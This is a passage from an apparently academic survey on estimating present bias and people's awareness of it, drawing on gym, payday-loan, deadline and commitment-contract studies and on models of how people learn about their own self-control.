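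The estimated β̂ was between 0.76 and 0.87 and β was between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on assumptions about risk. Borrowers therefore foresaw roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of their present bias. On average, they underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 4 percentage points, but the least experienced quarter underestimated it by 20. The researchers also asked 103 experts on payday lending and behavioural economics to predict the results, and the average expert expected borrowers to underestimate their future borrowing by 30 points.

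### Gyms

Studies of gyms provide the classic evidence of naivety, but they do not directly estimate β̂. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) found that members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month. Each visit cost them over $17, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Members who overestimated their attendance would make this mistake. But a sophisticated person might also choose a flat fee because it makes each visit free on the day, removing one reason to stay home. We therefore can't tell from the overpayment alone how much of the choice came from a wrong forecast.

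Acland and Levy (2015) paid people to attend a gym and asked them to predict how often they would go after the payments stopped. People greatly overestimated their attendance. The payments also created a lasting habit in some of them, which they did not foresee.

### Comparing the estimates

Most of these results can be compared using the share of present bias that people foresee, (1 − β̂)/(1 − β). The ranges for β and β̂ in the first two rows are those Cerrone et al. report for the published studies. The shares in the last three rows are calculated from the estimates above.

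| Study | Behaviour | β | β̂ | Share of bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | Transcription tasks | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 | 9–18% (individual estimates) |
| Fedyk | Character-recognition tasks | 0.82–0.86 | 1.03–1.05 | None |
| Cerrone et al. | Transcription tasks | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 | 57–67% |
| Allcott and colleagues | Payday borrowing | 0.74–0.83 | 0.76–0.87 | 76–92% |
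| Allcott and colleagues | Phone use | Not comparable | Not comparable | About 70% |

The estimates of β are much closer together than those of β̂, so a learner could borrow a β from these studies with more confidence than a β̂. The payday loan researchers suggest that their borrowers predicted well because the stakes were high and they had had many chances to learn. Phone users, too, were forecasting something they did every day, while the laboratory participants were forecasting an unfamiliar task.

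A person's awareness of her present bias may also differ between effort and money. Cerrone et al. found a correlation of 0.77 between people's β for effort and for money, but only 0.30 between the corresponding values of β̂. A learner who knows that someone predicts her work habits well can therefore infer little about how well she predicts her spending.

### Paying for honest forecasts

If a forecast has no consequences, people may answer carelessly or give the answer that makes them look good. The usual remedy is a bonus for accuracy. But a person controls whether a forecast about herself comes true, so she can use the bonus to commit herself to the behavior she forecasts.

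Suppose the woman at the gym were sophisticated and knew she would need a bonus of 1 to go on Tuesday. If a researcher offers her 2 for a correct forecast, she can predict that she will go. On Tuesday, the prospect of losing the 2 gets her there, and she gains a visit worth 14 to her in the long run. The researcher sees an accurate forecast and no sign of a self-control problem.

The bonus also distorts the answers of the partially naive woman with a β̂ of 0.8. She would now forecast going for any fee up to 10 instead of 8, since she expects the bonus to help persuade her later self. If she has forecast that she will go, she will then go for a fee of up to 1 instead of having to be paid 1. A researcher who ignored the bonus would estimate a β̂ of 0.87 and a β of 0.57. A smaller bonus causes a smaller error but gives her less reason to think about her answer.

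Fedyk tried to limit people's incentive to make their own forecasts come true by paying only 10 to 40 cents for each correct forecast and leaving half of the participants' forecasts unpaid. The results were similar in the paid and unpaid groups and for all sizes of bonus. She also argues that naive people would see little reason to bind themselves to a future choice. That argument is weaker where people are partly sophisticated, as the phone users and payday borrowers seem to be. Forecasts about other people don't create this incentive because the forecaster can't influence their choices.

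Cerrone et al. paid 20 pence if one randomly chosen forecast was within two jobs of the participant's later choice. This payment is unlikely to have made participants stick to their forecasts, but it also gave them little reason to forecast precisely. The average difference between forecast and actual present bias was about 0.2 jobs, far smaller than the two-job error allowed.

Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, gave people an incentive to forecast their own behavior honestly without rewarding them for acting as they forecast. Participants could win a prize on each of ten days if they remembered to log in to a website. Beforehand, they chose between this arrangement and a fixed probability of winning the prize whether or not they logged in. Someone who is indifferent when the fixed probability is 80 percent must expect to remember on 80 percent of days. She has no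 reason to exaggerate, because she would then turn down fixed probabilities that she prefers.

Le Yaouanq compared these answers with actual logins and classified 56 percent of participants as naive, 29 percent as sophisticated and 15 percent as too pessimistic. The method doesn't use β or δ, so it can detect wrong forecasts in people who don't fit the quasi-hyperbolic formula. It works best when everyone agrees on the right action. A person who thinks she may have a good reason to skip the gym will be reluctant to give up her freedom to decide, and the method could misclassify her as naive.

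### Other reasons for a wrong forecast

Le Yaouanq's participants were forgetful, which is different from being present-biased, and most of them were too optimistic. A wrong forecast is therefore weak evidence about β̂ until the researcher has ruled out other causes.

In the gym example, the woman would commit to a fee 6 higher than the fee at which she expects to go, which shows that she expects her later self to disagree with her. The fee at which she expects to go is 9 higher than the fee she accepts on the day. This shows only that her forecast was wrong, which could be due to many mistakes unrelated to present bias.

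Suppose a time-consistent person gets a benefit of 30 from exercise but thinks the effort will be 10 when it is really 16. In advance, she would commit to any fee up to 20 and forecast that she would be willing to pay that much, but on the day she would pay at most 14. A researcher who knew the true effort but not her mistake would calculate an e of 36, a β̂ of 1 and a β of 0.83. She would look like a fully naive person with a typical amount of present bias.

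One way to detect this mistake is to wait until she knows how hard the exercise is, then ask her on a single occasion about going today and going next week. She will accept the same fee for both if she has only misjudged the effort, but a lower fee for today if she is present-biased. The work experiments include this comparison, and their participants had already tried the tasks, so a fixed error about how unpleasant the work is can't easily explain the results.

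A misjudgement that changes with a person's mood or tiredness is harder to rule out. Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, models people who underestimate how much harder work becomes as they grow tired or bored. When rested in the morning, they plan to do more than they will want to do in the afternoon. Economists call this projection bias, because people project their present tastes onto the future. Researchers can test for it by asking people for the same forecast when they are fresh and when they are tired, since a wrong β̂ alone would give the same answer both times. Augenblick and Rabin found evidence of projection bias alongside present bias, with an effect of 4 to 12 percent on the number of tasks people wanted to do.

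A person may also mistakenly expect to have more free time next week than today. Asking her about both dates at once doesn't expose this error, because she expects next week's visit to be easier, but showing her a record of her past delays might. If she was wrong about her free time, the record should lower the fee she would commit to in advance, because she now expects the visit to be harder. If she is present-biased, the record may change her forecast but gives her no reason to value the visit less.

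Forgetting is easier to separate from present bias. A forgetful but time-consistent woman would accept a fee of 14 if someone asked her on Tuesday, but she might not turn up if nobody did. A reminder at the right moment would solve her problem, but it wouldn't help a woman who remembers the gym and needs a bonus to go.

Habits can also distort forecasts, because using a phone today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. The phone experiment separated habit from naivety by paying some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes less per day during the payments, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Participants had predicted this lasting effect quite accurately, so ignorance of the habit can't explain why the control group underestimated its use. Yet people hardly cut back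 in the weeks before the payments began, although a weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn. Their response was only 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who fully account for the habit. The researchers concluded that people can be aware of a habit when they make a forecast and ignore it when they act.

Some apparent present bias may come from a dislike of risk. Reddinger (2025) points out that only an immediate outcome is fully certain, since something can always interfere with a later one. A person who values certainty will therefore favour the present. In his experiment on work choices, present bias was stronger when outcomes were certain.

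### When a change of mind shows inconsistency

New information is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because time-consistent people also revise their plans when they learn something. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20 percent did when they unexpectedly got to choose again on the day. Researchers often cite this as a clear reversal of preferences.

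Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that a time-consistent person could reverse her choices much as a present-biased person does. Suppose that 80 percent of the time she will prefer an unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and that the other 20 percent she will feel overfull and prefer a healthy one by 5. She doesn't know in advance how she will feel. On average the healthy snack is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so she chooses it in advance and then changes her mind 80 percent of the time.

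They prove that, roughly, revised choices rule out time consistency only if someone chooses an option in advance that is worse than some available alternative in every circumstance that could arise on the day. With two snacks, she must always switch. If she sticks to her plan even occasionally, she could be time-consistent and have planned for rare circumstances in which the choice matters a great deal. The result holds even if the researcher observes her full ranking of the options in every circumstance. It assumes that she knows how likely each circumstance is, so someone who is time-consistent but too optimistic about her future circumstances could also always switch.

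Richer choices, such as how to divide work between several days, don't generally remove the problem. Strack and Taubinsky give an example in which the same choices imply present bias if a person learns her tastes on the day, and future bias if she learns them one period earlier.

Amounts of money provide much stronger evidence. Suppose the effort of going to the gym is 10 on half of all days and 22 on the other half, averaging 16, and the woman can't tell in advance which kind of day it will be. If she were time-consistent and had an e of 30, she would commit to a fee of up to 14. On the day, she would pay up to 20 if the effort was low and up to 8 if it was high, which also averages 14. If the fee were 10, she would commit to going and then regret it half the time, even without present bias. If she had a β of 0.5, she would still commit to a fee of up to 14, but on the day she would pay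 up to 5 if the effort was low and need a bonus of at least 7 if it was high, an average of −1. The difference between 14 and −1 reveals her bias, however much the effort varies.

This requires that a unit of money is worth the same to her whatever happens on the day. Strack and Taubinsky consider the assumption plausible for the work experiments by Augenblick and Rabin and by Fedyk. If the value of money also varies with circumstances, the researcher can only say that β lies between the lowest and highest estimates from separate occasions. If those estimates run from 0.4 to 1.1, the person may have no present bias.

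Strack and Taubinsky accept that people are time-inconsistent, but they ask how much of a change of mind comes from a stable trait and how much from the day's circumstances. Researchers can find out by observing the same person's revisions repeatedly, because stable differences in β would make each person revise in nearly the same way each time. In recent data that Strack and Taubinsky examined, such differences explained only a small part of the variation. A learner's estimate of β from one person's change of mind on one day may therefore mostly reflect that day's circumstances.

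## Reading naivety from commitments and deadlines

Economists have long treated a request for commitment as a sign that a person is present-biased and knows it. A learner can get the same kind of evidence by watching how the person responds when a deadline moves, without asking for forecasts or offering contracts.

### What a request for commitment shows

In the gym example, joining costs 1 and exercising costs 16 a period later. Suppose the benefit e is 30, the woman's β is ½, and on the day she joins, the gym offers her a contract that forces her to go. On that day, going is worth ½ × (30 − 16) = 7 to her, or 6 after the joining cost. She would pay up to 6 for the contract if she expected to stay at home without it. She expects to stay at home if 30β̂ is less than 16, which means a β̂ below 16/30, or about 0.53. A woman with a β̂ of 0.6 thinks she will go anyway, so she joins without the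 contract and then stays at home.

Accepting the contract therefore puts an upper limit on β̂, but a refusal is hard to interpret. A woman without present bias refuses because she doesn't need the contract, and a naive woman refuses because she wrongly thinks she doesn't. A woman whose β and β̂ are both 0.7 also refuses, because her bias is too mild to keep her at home. Accepting doesn't put a limit on β unless the learner rules out pessimists, who may buy a commitment they don't need.

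A learner who doesn't know e can use the price someone pays for the contract to bound her benefit and her β̂. Since β is at most 1, anyone who pays x must get a benefit of more than 17 + x, and her β̂ must be below 16/(17 + x). A payment of 2 puts β̂ below 0.84, and a payment of 6 puts it below 0.70. If the sophisticated woman who never joins the gym pays for the contract, her e can't be low.

### Why uncertainty lowers demand

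A commitment is less attractive to someone who might have a good reason to break it. Suppose the woman is already a member and that her effort is 10 on 60 percent of days, 24 on 20 percent and 40 on the other 20 percent. She learns which it is only on the day. In the long run she should go unless the effort is 40, but with a β of ½ she goes only when it is below 15. She may now choose a penalty, which she will pay and feel on the same day whenever she stays at home.

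To get herself to the gym when the effort is 24, she needs a penalty above 24 − 30β, which is 9. But she doesn't know her β, so she uses her belief β̂ and calculates 24 − 30β̂. Each extra visit is worth 6 in the long run, or 1.2 a day on average, but she also pays the penalty on days when the effort is 40 and she is right to stay at home.

| β̂ | Penalty she thinks she needs | Expected gain from extra visits | Expected penalties | Her choice |
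|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | 9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Refuses |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Accepts |
| 0.9 | 0 | None, since she expects to go anyway | 0 | Refuses |

The woman with a β̂ of 0.7 then stays at home when the effort is 24, because a penalty of 3 is too small, and she pays it on 40 percent of days without gaining anything. In this example, only people with a β̂ between 0.6 and 0.8 accept, and refusing is consistent with being either sophisticated or naive. If the effort were 40 on only 10 percent of days, the sophisticated woman would accept a penalty of 9, since she would expect to pay 0.9 to gain 1.2.

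Carrera and colleagues prove more generally that, under a broad range of conditions, nobody who fits the quasi-hyperbolic model wants a penalty contract if there is a moderate chance that the effort will exceed the benefit. For example, if the effort is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and exceeds the benefit at least 20 percent of the time, no one with a β̂ of 0.8 or more wants such a contract at any penalty. They also show that, with enough uncertainty, the contract looks worse to people who think they are more biased. Yet experimenters regularly find that a third or more of people accept commitments. Of the 33 studies of take-up that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, only eight discussed in depth whether something other than self-knowledge might explain why people accept.

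### Deadlines that students set themselves

A student who sets herself an early deadline gives up the chance to finish later and gains nothing she couldn't get by finishing early. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) let executive MBA students choose deadlines for their essays, with a penalty of 1 percent of the grade for each day late. About 70 percent chose a binding deadline before the last possible date. Students with no intermediate deadlines did worst, and those who spaced their own deadlines evenly improved.

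Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, reanalysed the original data and found weaker support. The improvement was significant only in final grades, which included other work, and not in the essays. In a second study, where people proofread for pay, deadlines improved performance but made people dislike the task more.

Bisin and Hyndman also ran an experiment at New York University. They paid students to put lists of 150 or 200 words into alphabetical order, either one list within a week for $20 or up to three lists within two weeks for $15 each. Students who missed a deadline lost the payment. Of the students who could set their own deadline, 31 percent did so for the single list, and between 33 and 62 percent did so for the first of three. The lowest figure came from a session that ended on the last day of classes, when students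 were probably busiest and valued flexibility most.

The deadlines didn't help. Students with three lists completed 47 percent of them when they had no intermediate deadlines, 41 percent with evenly spaced deadlines that the researchers imposed, and 37 percent when they could set their own. The difference between 47 and 37 percent was statistically significant. Students with a single list completed 57 percent when they could set a deadline and 46 percent when they couldn't, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

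Students had estimated their chance of finishing all three lists at between 83 and 90 percent. They seem to have overlooked how easily they would make mistakes and how soon they would get discouraged. Those who started a few hours before a deadline had less than a 50 percent chance of finishing, compared with at least 70 percent for those who started a week or more ahead. Of the students who gave up on the first list, 92 percent never tried the second. A learner that treated every missed deadline as a sign that β̂ exceeds β would therefore mistake overconfidence about a task for naivety about present bias.

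Bisin and Hyndman suggest that students also underestimated their own self-control. They call this partial naivety, but it implies a β̂ below β, which is excessive pessimism. Their evidence is that the students they classified as present-biased put off the single list but finished three lists as promptly as everyone else, and so didn't need the deadlines. However, they classified students by using survey answers to predict who would set a deadline. This doesn't measure β independently, so the students may instead have been cautious or organised differently.

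### Contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less

Carrera and colleagues tested whether people accept commitments for reasons unrelated to self-control. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The second option can't pay more than the first, so a time-consistent person has no reason to choose it. Yet 64 percent chose it when it required 8 visits, 49 percent for 12 and 32 percent for 16.

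They also offered $80 on condition that people went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Nobody who wants help to exercise more should choose this, but between 27 and 34 percent did. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less.

Carrera and colleagues attribute the take-up of unwanted commitment contracts to people misjudging complicated offers or liking to say yes. They point out that even errors that are equally likely in both directions inflate take-up when few people want a contract. If 5 percent of people want one and everyone chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time, 14 percent will accept, most of them by mistake.

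Take-up was also only weakly related to β and β̂, which the researchers estimated separately from forecasts and from how much people valued incentives, and which averaged 0.55 and 0.84. The researchers showed a randomly chosen group of participants their own past attendance and told them that members of the gym tended to overestimate their attendance. This lowered the group's average β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78 and made them less likely to accept a contract to exercise more. If take-up measured self-knowledge, it should have risen. The fall fits the example with uncertain effort, where the sophisticated woman refuses a contract that the partially naive one accepts. Brodeur (2024) rechecked the analysis and confirmed Carrera and colleagues' main results.

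### People who buy a commitment and then fail

*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) explains why partially naive people are especially likely to choose a commitment that doesn't work. Someone who sets her own penalty will choose the smallest one she thinks will keep her to the plan, because she may have to pay it if she falls ill or loses her income. If her β̂ is even slightly above β, that penalty is too small, so she breaks the plan and pays the penalty as well. Fully naive people avoid this loss because they see no need for a penalty.

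John tested this with a bank in the Philippines. Of 913 people planning a large expense, such as school fees, a random half was offered a savings account that required fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. Those who opened it chose the penalty they would pay to charity if they missed too many deposits. Another quarter could open an account that restricted withdrawals until they reached a savings goal or a date, and the rest formed a control group. By the date people had set for their expense, the offer of the fixed-deposit account had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, about three days' wages, while the control group had saved 27. But 55 percent of those who opened the account defaulted, which cost them 150 to 300 pesos.

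Most customers either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. Illness or bad luck would have struck at various times, so John doubts that it explains most defaults. She built a rough measure of sophistication by combining people's reversals in choices over time with how tempted they said they felt. Among people with the same degree of time inconsistency, the more sophisticated were less likely to open the account. The more sophisticated people who did open it chose higher penalties and defaulted less, as her model predicts.

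These are correlations, and John discusses other possible causes, including overoptimism about income, conflict within households and persuasive marketers. Customers who stopped immediately might also have agreed to the offer without much thought, like the gym members who accepted contracts both to go more often and to go less often.

John compared her results with those of earlier experiments. Bai and colleagues offered people with high blood pressure the chance to pay for doctor's visits in advance. Giné and colleagues offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test. Kaur and colleagues offered data-entry workers a contract that cut their pay if they missed a target.

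| Commitment | Accepted | Followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deposits with a penalty (John) | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| Restricted withdrawals (John) | 42% | 21% made another deposit |
| Prepaid doctor's visits (Bai and colleagues) | About 14% | 34% attended at least one |
| Savings at stake on a nicotine test (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 34% passed |
| Pay cut for missing a target (Kaur and colleagues) | 36% | 97% met the target |

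According to Carrera and colleagues, Bai and colleagues estimated the distribution of β and β̂ from the contracts people chose, and concluded that many were partially naive and that the contracts probably left people worse off. Data-entry workers may have done so much better because they stood to lose half a day's earnings and set themselves modest targets. A large enough penalty will get even someone who has misjudged her β to meet her target, so meeting it does not show that she is sophisticated.

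What a failure reveals depends on the penalty. If the woman at the gym chooses a penalty of 3 for days when the effort is 24, her β̂ is about (24 − 3)/30 = 0.7. If she then stays at home on such a day, her β is below 0.7, but the learner can't tell how far below without observing her under larger penalties until one works.

### Adding an option that she doesn't use

Heidhues and Strack proved that almost any β is compatible with when people finish a task under a single deadline. *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation* (Freeman 2021) shows that a researcher can learn more by changing which dates are available, without knowing how unpleasant the task is on any of them.

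Suppose someone with a β of ½ must do a task once. It takes 4 units of effort on day 1, 6 on day 2 and 10 on day 3, and she knows this in advance.

| Days available | Naive | Sophisticated | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Day 2 | Day 2 | Day 1 |
| 1 and 3 | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Day 3 | Day 1 | Day 1 |

With two days available, both present-biased types wait for day 2, because half of 6 is less than 4. On day 1, neither would choose to wait until day 3, because half of 10 is more than 4.

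When all three days are available, the naive woman waits on day 1 because she expects to do the task on day 2. On day 2, she compares 6 with half of 10 and waits again, so she finishes on day 3. If the researcher cancels day 2, she finishes on day 1, even though she would not have used day 2. The sophisticated woman foresees that she would let day 2 pass, so she acts on day 1. If the researcher cancels day 3, she finishes on day 2, so the earlier deadline makes her finish later.

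Freeman proves that these patterns are general. An extra option can only make waiting look better to a naive person, so one that she doesn't use may delay her but never makes her finish earlier. A sophisticated person ignores an extra option that she knows she won't take. If she would take it, she either takes it or acts beforehand to prevent herself from doing so, so an unused option never delays her. The proof doesn't rely on the quasi-hyperbolic formula. Under that formula, a delay caused by an unused option shows that β̂ is above β, and an earlier finish shows that β̂ is below 1. A partially naive person can show both patterns in different tasks.

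If the researcher does know the costs and β, he can also measure β̂. The woman in the example expects to act on day 2 if 6 is at most 10β̂, so she finishes on day 3 if her β̂ is at least 0.6 and on day 1 if it is lower. Changing the cost of day 2 moves this cutoff, and any cost between 5 and 8 gives a usable test, with a cutoff between 0.5 and 0.8.

The method depends on the person knowing the costs in advance. Suppose a time-consistent woman faces a cost of 4 on day 1 and 7 on day 3, and finishes on day 1. The researcher then adds day 2, when the cost will be either 0 or 12 with equal probability. Waiting now has an expected cost of 3.5, so she waits. Half the time, the day 2 cost is 12 and she finishes on day 3, just like a naive person. An earlier finish is harder to explain this way, because gaining a later option never makes waiting less attractive to a time-consistent person. But Freeman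 notes that someone who finds temptation tiring to resist may also want to act early to avoid it, even if her preferences never change.

### Which choices to collect

Abbring and colleagues wrote in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that they knew of no study that had formally used people's willingness to restrict their choices to identify a model like theirs. The experiments above suggest which choices a researcher should collect for such a study.

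He would offer each person a contract to do more of something and a matching contract to do less, at several prices. He would let her choose the penalty from a list, record whether she follows through and when she stops, and find out how often her circumstances make it sensible to stop. Separately, he would give her a small task with known costs and vary which days are available, as in Freeman's method. He should keep the task the same each time and randomise the order, so that the effects of practice aren't mistaken for a reversal.

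Each choice then adds a factor to the likelihood. Let W₁ be the value to today's self of her best plan if she accepts a contract, and W₀ its value if she refuses. Both depend on a forecast that uses β̂. The probability that she accepts is

P(accept) = r + (1 − r) / (1 + exp(−α(W₁ − W₀)))

where r is the chance that she is someone who accepts whatever she is offered. If she can choose among several penalties, the learner applies softmax to the whole list. Once she has a contract with penalty D, the probability that she exercises on a day with effort c is

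P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(βe + D − c)))

which depends on β and not on β̂. Take-up and the size of the penalty therefore mostly inform the learner about β̂, while follow-through informs it about β. The model needs a separate term for overconfidence about the task itself, or the learner will treat missed deadlines like those of Bisin and Hyndman's students as present bias.

A learner that leaves out r will conclude that too many people are aware of their bias. Suppose that 20 percent of people have a β̂ low enough to want the contract, that 30 percent accept any offer whatever their β̂, and that the rest choose correctly. When someone accepts, a learner that sets r to 0 assigns probability 1 to her β̂ being low. The correct probability is only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 45 percent. Offering her the matching contract to do less as well shows whether she accepts any offer. If she refuses it, her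 β̂ must be low, and if she accepts both, the probability returns to 20 percent. This works only if the people who make mistakes on one offer also tend to make them on the other. The overlap that Carrera and colleagues found suggests that they do. If mistakes were independent, her response to the second offer would not help the learner interpret her response to the first.

Noise affects Freeman's reversals too. Suppose that in the three-day task, each decision to act or wait goes wrong 10 percent of the time.

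| Type | Adding day 2 moves her from day 1 to day 3 | Adding day 3 moves her from day 2 to day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 73% | 9% |
| Sophisticated | 8% | 81% |
| Time-consistent | 1% | 9% |

Either reversal favours one present-biased type over the other by a factor of 9. If people chose wrongly 30 percent of the time, the factor would fall to 2.3, and the researcher would need to see the same reversal in three separate tasks for the evidence to be at least as strong.

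## When people learn about their own present bias

Repeating a task to measure a person's naivety may change that naivety, because she can see what she did last time. So far β̂ has been a fixed number, as it must be in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, where the person is certain of her belief and no evidence can shift it. Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, points out that such a person might contradict her own forecast in every period and never revise it. To allow for learning, a modeller has to let her be unsure of her β.

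### Updating from skipped visits

Suppose each visit to the gym brings a member a later benefit of 30. The effort of going is 10 on 40 percent of days, 20 on another 40 percent and 40 on the remaining 20 percent. With a β of 0.8 she goes whenever the effort is below 24, so she skips 20 percent of days. With a β of 0.5 she goes only when it is below 15, so she skips 60 percent. She doesn't know which β she has, but initially thinks there is an 80 percent chance it is 0.8 and a 20 percent chance it is 0.5. Afterwards she remembers whether she went, but not how much effort it would have taken that day.

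When she skips a visit, she updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying her probability for each β by the chance of a skip under that β. This gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the milder bias and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the stronger one, so her probability for the milder bias falls from 80 percent to 0.16/0.28, or 57 percent. A second skipped visit lowers it to 31 percent. Her forecast of skipping the next visit rises from 28 percent to 37 percent after the first skip and 48 percent after the second.

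Each visit she makes doubles the odds she gives to a β of 0.8, and each one she skips cuts them to a third. If her β is really 0.5, she will typically skip six of her first ten planned visits, and the probability she gives to 0.8 will then be 8 percent. After twenty planned visits at the same rate, it will be 0.2 percent. By this reckoning, naivety should vanish within months for anything people do weekly, as long as they initially give the true β some probability.

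### Commitment that ends the lesson

Ali shows how people can stop learning about their present bias before they fully understand it. He models a person as a far-sighted Planner, who makes commitments in advance, and an impulsive Doer, who acts on the day. The Planner doesn't know how easily the Doer gives in to temptation and can find out only by leaving the Doer free to choose.

Suppose that before each visit the gym member can commit herself to going, however much effort it turns out to take. Since the effort averages 20, committing is worth 10 a visit in the long run. Not committing is worth 12 if her β is 0.8, because she then skips only the days she should, and 8 if it is 0.5. If she considers only the next visit, she commits once she thinks the probability that her β is 0.8 is below 50 percent, which happens if she skips her first two visits. From then on she goes every time, whatever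 her β is, so she learns nothing more about it.

If her β is 0.5, she has made the right choice. If it is 0.8, she has had bad luck and will lose 2 on every later visit. A woman with a β of 0.8 has a 4 percent chance of skipping her first two visits and a roughly 15 percent chance of eventually binding herself by mistake. Someone who cares about later visits would tolerate more lapses, because the information is useful to her. But Ali proves that in this kind of problem there is always a point at which she gives up, and that a person with good self-control may reach it.

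The opposite mistake, being too optimistic, can't last, because a person who makes it doesn't restrict her future choices and so keeps seeing evidence that she is wrong. In Ali's model, any permanent error therefore leaves β̂ below β, outside the range that O'Donoghue and Rabin allow. Ali suggests that this may help explain why some people live by needlessly rigid rules.

A milder commitment avoids the trap. Suppose the member pays 4.8 before each possible visit and gets 6 back if she goes. With either β, she now goes when the effort is 10 or 20 and stays home when it is 40. The payments cancel out on average, and she gets the full 12. She can no longer discover her β from her visits, but she does as well as if she knew it, which is what Ali means by adequate learning. If the effort could take any value, the two types would still go at different rates, and she would continue to learn.

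Ali's general condition for successful learning is that some commitment fully binds the people who need it while leaving others some freedom. Saving satisfies this condition because someone who locks away a minimum amount each period can still save more, and she learns how tempted she is from how often she does. An analyst therefore has better grounds for assuming sophistication in experienced savers with access to illiquid accounts than in people who can choose only between total freedom and a total ban. Ali used a Planner and a Doer partly because the quasi-hyperbolic saving model has so many sophisticated solutions that it is hard to say which one a person would learn to follow.

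### Blaming the circumstances

People also have to decide why they failed. Suppose the gym member considers a third possibility, that her β is 0.8 but the effort is above 24 on 60 percent of days. This predicts exactly the same visits as a β of 0.5 with ordinary days, so if she starts out thinking that hard days are twice as likely an explanation as a strong bias, she will still think so after a thousand visits. Ali gives a similar example in which a person who gets no feedback about past costs may keep committing too little forever.

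*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) studies someone who never doubts her β̂ and attributes every surprise to something else. She remembers what she did but not the passing reasons for it. Suppose each extra hour at a party causes 10 units of harm later, and her β is 0.5 but she is sure it is 0.8. She judges how much fun a party will be by giving equal weight to her general opinion of parties and her impression that evening. She keeps staying longer than she predicted, so she concludes that she enjoys parties more than she thought.

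Her opinion stops changing when she overrates the fun of an hour by

(β̂ − β) × harm / (1 − weight on her general opinion) = 0.3 × 10 / 0.5 = 6.

By then she correctly predicts how long she will stay. But on the night she counts half of the 6 units, which offsets 3 of the 5 units of harm she would otherwise feel. She therefore stays as long as a woman with an accurate opinion of parties and a β of 0.2.

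Heidhues and colleagues call this apparent sophistication, and it can mislead analysts in opposite directions. An analyst who knows how much fun parties really are for her, and looks only at how long she stays, will estimate a β of 0.2. Another analyst, who asks for her forecasts and for what she would pay now to leave the next party earlier, will conclude that she is sophisticated with a β of 0.8, because her forecasts are right and her payment reflects the 0.8 she believes in.

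### Avoiding the evidence

A person may also put off learning about her own present bias. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, assume that she revises her beliefs only if she takes time to reflect. They describe someone who should start an apprenticeship now, because she would never finish a university degree. She thinks she probably has the self-control for university and plans to apply next year, then makes the same plan again the year after.

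If reflection takes effort, present bias makes people postpone it like any other chore. Christensen and Murooka show that people may postpone it even when it takes no effort, but only if their future selves disagree about how to weigh the dates after them, as happens under hyperbolic but not quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

Others may look at the record but remember it selectively. If the gym member has a β of 0.5 and forgets half of her skipped visits, but treats what she remembers as complete, her confidence that her β is 0.8 falls about seven times more slowly than if she remembered them all. If she forgets two-thirds of them, it rises towards certainty. Heidhues and colleagues cite evidence that people give good news about themselves more weight than bad news, which would have a similar effect.

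Thinking well of oneself can also be useful. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, summarise Bénabou and Tirole's 2004 theory, in which people can't directly recall their deeper preferences and have to infer them from their past actions. A lapse today then damages a person's confidence in her later self-control, which gives her a reason to resist that is separate from today's stakes.

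Suppose the gym member has a β of 0.8, has already skipped one visit and faces an effort of 40. She ought to stay at home, because the benefit of going is only 30. But a second skip would lower her confidence to 31 percent and lead her to bind herself, losing 2 on each later visit. Going today feels 16 worse than staying at home (40 − 0.8 × 30), while losing 2 on each of n later visits feels like a loss of 1.6n. She therefore goes if doing so would keep her unbound for more than ten later visits. A learner that ignored her motive to protect her confidence would infer that the benefit of exercise exceeds 50. The motive is weaker if she remembers that she went only to protect her confidence, because the visit is then weaker evidence about her β.

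Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, review the wider economic literature that treats identity as a set of beliefs about oneself.

### What people learn from one week to the next

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann tested how well people learn from their own behaviour. They paid participants to do up to 40 screens of a tedious computer task on each of two dates, about a week apart. Some days before each date, participants chose how many screens they wanted to commit to and estimated their chance of doing at least 20. The results cover 168 people who remained free to decide how many screens to do on both dates.

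| At least 20 screens | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it in advance | 70.2% | 58.3% |
| Average predicted chance | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Did it | 53.6% | 43.5% |

Before doing any work, participants estimated a 61.4 percent chance that they would do 20 screens on the second date. After the first date, they lowered this estimate to 53.7 percent, which reduced their error from 18 percentage points to 10.

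Participants' behavior on the first date was good evidence of what they would do later. Of those who did at least 20 screens on that date, 73 percent did at least 20 later, compared with 9 percent of the others. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann calculated that a perfect Bayesian with the participants' initial beliefs would have predicted 16.9 percent for people who had done fewer than 20 screens and 85.0 percent for the rest. The participants themselves predicted 19.2 and 83.6 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant. They were still too optimistic because of their initial beliefs.

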